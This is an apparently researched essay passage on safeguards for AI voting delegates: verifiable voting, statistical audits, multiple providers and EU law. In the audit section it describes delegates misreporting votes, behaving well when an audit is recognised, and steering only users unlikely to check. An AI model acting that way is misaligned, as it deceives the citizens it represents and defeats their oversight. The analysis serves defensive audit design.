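A long time in office is weak evidence by itself that control has become permanent. Sweden's Social Democrats led the government almost without interruption from 1932 to 1976, then lost an election and left. The best test is whether a government leaves after losing, but the result comes too late to serve as a warning. Other signs could appear years earlier, while voters could still remove the people responsible, such as a rule that makes welfare payments depend on having a delegate or a decision to share delegates' profiles with the police.

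## Which safeguards answer which risk

Most proposed safeguards for AI delegates deal with misreporting, few with preference shaping, and almost none with agenda control. Filters against prompt injection may keep out some hostile text, but they don't restrain the operator. Every safeguard also takes money or attention and requires citizens to trust somebody, such as an auditor or the developer of an open model. The most developed ideas come from election security, where researchers have spent about twenty years working out how to check a result without trusting the computers that produced it.

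### Checking a vote without trusting the software

*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. To test a system, Rivest suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all its software. If the attacker could then rig the election without leaving evidence, the system is not software-independent. Paper ballots pass this test even when a scanner counts them, because officials can recount the paper by hand. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records fails, because a recount would just repeat whatever the software had stored.

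Rivest (2025), in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, recommends verifying the election result instead of the machine, since nobody can test complex software thoroughly enough to prove it correct. Officials with paper ballots can check a random sample by hand, often between 0.1% and 10% of the ballots. Rivest adds that with such an audit, even one of the candidates could supply the software.

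Online votes leave no paper record to check. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) describes how voters could check them electronically in three steps.

1. Cast as intended: the voter's device encrypts her vote, turning it into a code that only the holder of a secret key can read. She can produce several encrypted ballots, cast one, and have the others opened to see whether they contain what she chose. The device doesn't know which ballots she will open, so cheating is risky.
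2. Recorded as cast: the election authority posts every encrypted vote on a public list. The voter, or somebody she trusts, looks for the code on her receipt.
3. Tallied as recorded: the authority publishes a mathematical proof that the total matches the encrypted votes. Anyone can check the proof, using software from any source they like, without learning how any individual voted.

The checks work only if voters carry them out, but a small share of voters is enough. If devices altered 1% of ballots and voters opened 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered ballot would be $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

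The receipt has to convince the voter that the system recorded her choice without letting her prove that choice to a landlord or a vote-buyer. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) identifies this as a challenge for the first check in particular. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) recommends also checking the list of people who voted, so that nobody can add ballots for voters who don't exist. It treats recovery after a failed check as an open problem. Benaloh and colleagues warn that people could discredit an honest election by falsely claiming that their votes had disappeared.

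Encryption can also stop officials from counting valid votes. On 8 March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-City couldn't open an electronic ballot box holding 2,048 votes, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel*. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code, and none worked. The missing votes couldn't have changed the results, but Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) reports that the Federal Chancellery considered the voters' political rights violated. The canton planned to pause its e-voting trials until the end of the year.

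Rivest thinks internet voting is at best years away from being ready for public elections. AI delegates that voted online would have the same unsolved problems, even if every delegate represented its owner's wishes exactly.

### A correct count of an unfaithful vote

Suppose the tenant's delegate votes yes on the housing bill when she would have voted no. The delegate encrypts the yes correctly, the code appears on the public list, and anyone can confirm that the total includes it. All three checks succeed even though the system has misreported her view.

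The cast-as-intended check compares the encrypted ballot with the voter's selection. If the delegate both makes the selection and runs the check, it compares the ballot with its own choice. The tenant could run the check herself, but she would first have to decide how she wanted to vote, which is the task she gave the delegate.

Rivest acknowledges a similar gap in ordinary voting machines. A screen might influence the voter by showing one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. He places this outside software independence because there is no correct result to compare with until the voter has chosen. With an AI delegate, most opportunities for interference come before the choice is made, while the system builds the voter's profile, reads about the bill and picks a side.

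A delegate that votes fails Rivest's test because an attacker who secretly replaced its model could change the outcome without leaving any record of what citizens would have chosen. A paper ballot provides that record because the voter marks it herself. For delegates, the nearest equivalent is to ask some of their owners directly.

### An audit by random sample

The operator first publishes its delegates' votes in encrypted form, so that it can't alter them later. An independent auditor then draws a random sample of users and asks each one how she would vote on the same question. The auditor mustn't show her how her delegate voted, because the Swedish choice-blindness experiments suggest that she might accept its answer as her own. The auditor decrypts the votes of these users' delegates only after the users have answered, and then compares the votes with the answers.

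The auditor counts errors by direction, because a single total would hide deliberate steering among honest errors. Suppose honest errors change 10% of all votes from yes to no and another 10% from no to yes. If the operator then changes a further 5% from yes to no, 15% of votes are wrong in one direction and 10% in the other, a gap of five percentage points.

To calculate how many people the auditor needs, score each mistaken no as +1, each mistaken yes as −1 and each correct vote as 0. In an honest system the average is zero. With steering it is 0.05, and 25% of the scores aren't zero. The required sample is

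$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{0.25-0.05^2}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

or about 800 citizens in round numbers. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that an audit of an honest system would raise a false alarm about one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning that it would detect this amount of steering four times in five. Among 800 people, the auditor should expect about 120 mistaken noes and 80 mistaken yeses, and would raise the alarm at a difference of about 28.

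An audit doesn't need a larger sample for a larger electorate, but it needs a much larger one to detect smaller amounts of steering. In the earlier example of ten million voters, a provider with two million delegates had to change 5% of their votes to defeat a measure with 51% support, and an audit of 800 of its users would probably detect this. The base-model developer in that example needed to change only 2.5% of votes, which would take a sample of about 2,800 to detect. If support were 50.1%, the provider would need to change only 0.5%, and the auditor would need a sample of about 64,000.

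The audit has to be this large mostly because delegates make honest mistakes. If they otherwise made no errors, any mismatch would be suspicious, and a sample of 32 citizens would give the same 80% chance of finding at least one altered vote. Making delegates more accurate would therefore reduce the number of citizens an audit needs, as well as making the delegates more useful.

An anonymous poll of about 800 people could detect the same five-point gap by comparing their answers with the published total, and nobody would need to link a citizen to her delegate's vote. However, if tenants were more willing than landlords to answer, the poll would lean towards tenants' views. Comparing each person with her own delegate avoids most of that problem, though delegates might still be less accurate in representing people who refuse to answer.

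An alarm doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since an audit would also flag accidental one-sided errors like those of the Brazilian models. Those errors are still worth finding. False alarms are a bigger nuisance, because a city that audited 100 honest votes a year would expect about five. It would therefore need a second sample before accusing anyone.

Somebody also has to draw the sample. Erikson proposes that a politically independent agency oversee audits of chatbots' voting advice, but notes that countries such as Canada have no suitable agency. As a stopgap, governments or companies could give universities or civil society groups the money and data to audit the chatbots. The law could instead require companies to hire their own auditors, which would be easier to arrange, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

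### What the audit can miss

An operator may behave well when it recognises an audit. Rivest raises this objection to testing voting machines during an election, because malicious code might receive a signal that it is being tested. An auditor who registered invented citizens to test delegates would face the same problem if the invented profiles looked unusual. Sampling real votes after the operator has committed to them is better, because there is no separate test to recognise.

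The operator may still be able to guess who will answer an auditor. Benaloh and colleagues stress that a voting device must not be able to predict which voters won't check it. A delegate's operator would have good evidence for such predictions because it can see who reads the reports and corrects mistakes. It could steer only the people who never check, a group that includes most Habermolt users, and many of them would probably ignore the auditor's message too. Paying people to answer the auditor would help.

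The audit also can't detect preference shaping that has already worked, because the citizen's answer will match her delegate's vote. An audit that found no errors might even be a sign of such shaping. A trial comparing people with and without delegates could reveal it, but the trial would be slow, and some people would have to wait for a delegate.

Recording why users revise their opinions would help a little. Low and colleagues couldn't tell whether a user who revised an opinion on their platform was correcting her agent or had changed her mind. They suggest asking her. Auditors could then see how often people changed their minds after talking to their agents, although someone who had come to believe her agent's mistake would report neither a correction nor a change of mind.

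### Who runs the delegate

A citizen who ran the delegate on her own computer could keep her profile and instructions away from any company. An operator could no longer change thousands of votes overnight by editing a prompt. She would still have to trust the model's developer and whoever supplies its updates. She would also have to protect the delegate from attackers herself, and many people have neither the skill nor the equipment to do that. Citizens with better computers might get better representation. Habermolt's user-run agents suggest that running a delegate at home also wouldn't remove the underlying model's tendencies.

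Open models allow outsiders to run tests without the developer's permission. A university, for example, could send the same thousand profiles to two versions of a model and publish the differences in their outputs. But attackers could also practise on an open model, and publishing a model does not prove that a particular delegate uses it. Rivest similarly says he would be happy for all voting machine software to be public, but that there is no good way to determine whether a machine is running the right software. Public ownership would make a model's operators accountable to elected officials instead of shareholders, which is an advantage only while citizens can remove those officials.

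Having several providers limits how many votes one company can change. A citizen could also give her profile to models from three providers and let her delegate vote only when all three agree. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of questions and are wrong on only 1.5% of those. She would have to answer the other 48% herself. If the models shared all their errors, they would always agree and would still be wrong 20% of the time. Real models share some of their errors, so she would get less protection than if the errors were independent.

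Rivest doubts a comparable proposal for voting machines, in which systems from different vendors would record the same votes in parallel. He thinks it would be hard to require in practice and unlikely to remove the dependence on software. Using several vendors seems more practical for AI delegates that only advise, since a citizen can ask three chatbots the same question without any vendor's cooperation.

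A right to switch delegates helps only after someone has discovered a problem, and it works better if a citizen can take her profile with her. But a profile that is easy to export is also easier to steal, and easier for someone like a landlord to demand. The details a new delegate needs would also reveal her politics to anyone else who obtained the profile.

Switching also doesn't undo what a faulty delegate has already done. Low and colleagues report that correcting an agent's profile on Habermolt affected only its future opinions. Users had to find and fix each earlier opinion themselves, so the most active agents could leave their owners with the most work. A city would need a rule for reopening decisions that had relied on a faulty delegate, and a time limit so that those decisions eventually became final.

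### When a person has to decide

Requiring citizens to confirm important votes can prevent misreporting, but only if they think about the question. The OECD warns that people may accept AI output without scrutiny, and an "approve" button would encourage this. It would be better to ask citizens for their own answer before showing them the AI delegate's choice. This takes more of their time, and they will stop reading the requests if too many arrive.

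If the operator decides which votes are important enough to confirm, it can ask one side for confirmation more often than the other. A fixed rule that applied to everyone would be safer.

Confirmation is most valuable in close votes, where an operator could change the result by changing a few votes. Suppose a city held an ordinary ballot whenever delegates reported between 45% and 55% support. To defeat the measure with 51% support and avoid a ballot, the provider with two million delegates would have to push reported support below 45% by changing more than 600,000 votes. That is 30% of the votes it handles, compared with 5% without the ballot rule. An audit of about 40 of its users would have an 80% chance of detecting steering on that scale.

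This combination seems more promising than either safeguard alone, but close votes may be common, and each would require a campaign and a count. An operator could also force an unnecessary ballot by moving a result from 56% to 55%. That would waste money and delay the decision, but citizens would still make it themselves.

Limiting AI to advice is a stricter safeguard. Citizens mark their own ballots, so an AI delegate can't misreport their votes, and officials can recount the paper ballots. Bad advice from the AI can still mislead citizens. The limit also gives up much of what advocates want from delegates, because citizens still have no more time to vote. People who would have let a delegate vote for them may not vote at all.

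A ban on advice would sacrifice still more. Erikson considers Brazil's blanket ban too broad and would prefer disclosure rules and audits. For now, it seems better to allow advice but not delegated ballots. This keeps most of the help people now seek from chatbots, and the main argument for also allowing delegated ballots depends on AI delegates being faithful to voters in ways nobody has yet demonstrated.

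The OECD accepts that simulated citizens may have narrow uses, such as representing future generations in long-term planning, but says governments shouldn't treat simulations as a substitute for their duty to involve real people.

### Where the safeguards leave gaps

Agenda control needs its own safeguard, because the operator could still choose what to ask even if every other measure worked. A city could have a separate body set the wording, the order of votes and the counting rule before anyone sees the delegates' predictions, and let citizens add questions by petition. This would prevent the operator from trying every voting order and picking the one it liked. But it would slow the process, and the body would have political interests of its own.

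| Safeguard | Misreporting | Preference shaping | Agenda control | Whom citizens must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end verification | Only after the delegate has chosen | No | No | Enough people to carry out the checks | Complexity, and votes lost with a key |
| Random-sample audit | Yes, if one-sided and large enough | Only with a comparison group | No | The auditor | Hundreds of people's time per vote |
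| Delegate run by the citizen | Stops an operator's edits | Partly | No | The model's developer | Skill, equipment and security |
| Open or public model | Makes testing easier | Makes testing easier | No | Whoever runs the model | Attackers can practise on open models |
| Several providers | If their errors differ | If their influence differs | No | Providers' claims to be separate | More questions for the citizen |
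| Right to switch | After discovery | After discovery | Rarely | Whoever exposes the problem | Profiles become easier to steal |
| Human confirmation | If the citizen answers first | No | Only under a fixed rule | Whoever writes the rule | Attention |
| AI limited to advice | Protects the ballot, not the advice | No | No | The adviser's sources and motives | Citizens can vote on fewer questions |
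| Rules fixed in advance | No | No | Yes | The body that fixes them | Delay |

Preference shaping is the hardest risk to prevent. The tenant can protect herself from an operator that wants to change her mind by running her own delegate, but this doesn't protect her from a model that training has made too agreeable. Using several providers exposes her to more than one influence, as reading several newspapers does. With either safeguard, she still can't know what she would have thought without the delegates.

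### The law in late 2026

European law covers parts of this problem, mostly through rules written with other products in mind. The broadest is the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

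A delegate that secretly promoted the housing bill might well meet most of these conditions, but significant harm would be the hardest to show. The harm is obvious if the delegate persuades the tenant to support a bill that leads to the demolition of her home. But if it moves thousands of people slightly towards a policy that reasonable people support, a regulator would have trouble identifying who was harmed and how. The definition of manipulation as hidden influence doesn't require harm, so the ban misses some manipulation that a citizen might reasonably object to.

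The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Recital 62* excludes tools whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) notes that high-risk systems may enter the EU market only after a risk assessment. Providers of these election-related systems can carry out the required assessment themselves.

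Companies don't yet have to meet these duties, which include keeping logs, managing risks and allowing human oversight. The amending law that postponed them, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

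Even then, coverage will depend on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines largely by what the provider says in its instructions and advertising. A system sold as a "ballot adviser" would probably be classified as high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer questions about voting might not. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, which may clarify the boundary.

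A delegate that explained its advice would clearly expose its owner to its output, but if it voted silently, its operator could try to claim the exception for tools that people aren't exposed to. That would be a poor reading of a provision meant for campaign logistics, since the delegate's vote would directly affect the result. Still, the gap shows that the drafters were thinking of software that influences voters and didn't obviously provide for software that votes in their place.

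### Political adverts and political data

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires clear labels on political adverts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission consults stakeholders on the Political Advertising Regulation*. The regulation covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so a builders' association that paid for a favourable paragraph in a delegate's briefing would probably have to disclose it. It also bans targeting political adverts online through profiling based on political opinions, even with the person's consent. A delegate's profile would be an obvious source of data for such targeting.

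Erikson reports that major online platforms responded by refusing all political adverts in the EU. This reduces one risk, but a rule about adverts does little to stop a company from slanting its own product for its own reasons. It is uncertain whether the builders' association's instructions to its own delegate would count as advertising, though the regulation covers some messages that organisations produce in-house.

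The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about political opinions. A company normally needs a citizen's explicit consent to process such data, unless another specific exception applies. A 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this protection broadly, so it may cover opinions that a delegate infers from her music or slang as well as those she states. She can ask to see her data, correct it or have it deleted. She can also switch to a competitor and take the data she provided with her, but regulators don't interpret this right as covering conclusions the company has drawn about her, so she might have to leave behind the model of her it built from her answers.

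Privacy law may also complicate audits. The Future of Life Institute text contains a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, as an exception, to find and correct bias. A provider could use this exception to check whether its delegates misread conservatives more often than liberals. But the article forbids giving other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor would need another legal basis, most simply the consent of each person in the sample. Auditors have to contact those people anyway, so the obstacle is manageable, although another request for consent will probably reduce the number who answer.

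### What a private delegate would escape

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires participating states to take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Of these laws, it comes closest to addressing preference shaping in general. But the convention binds only states that ratify it, and each state can choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. A citizen couldn't use the convention by itself to make a company change her delegate.

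Suppose a private company sold the tenant an AI delegate and her city used it to consult residents about the housing bill. The GDPR would govern her profile, the advertising regulation would cover paid messages, and the AI Act's ban would apply to seriously harmful manipulation. The Act's high-risk category probably wouldn't apply, even after December 2027, because a consultation is neither an election nor a referendum. It probably wouldn't cover votes by shareholders or members of online organisations either, although the use of AI systems is most advanced there.

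These rules would leave agenda control almost entirely uncovered. A company could still choose which questions its delegates ask, in what order, and when they consult their owners, as long as it avoids prohibited manipulation. Ordinary rules on public consultation may limit the city, but they do not apply directly to its supplier. The city could close part of the gap with a contract that requires the company to record every question and setting, submit to random audits, and leave the wording and the counting rule to the council.
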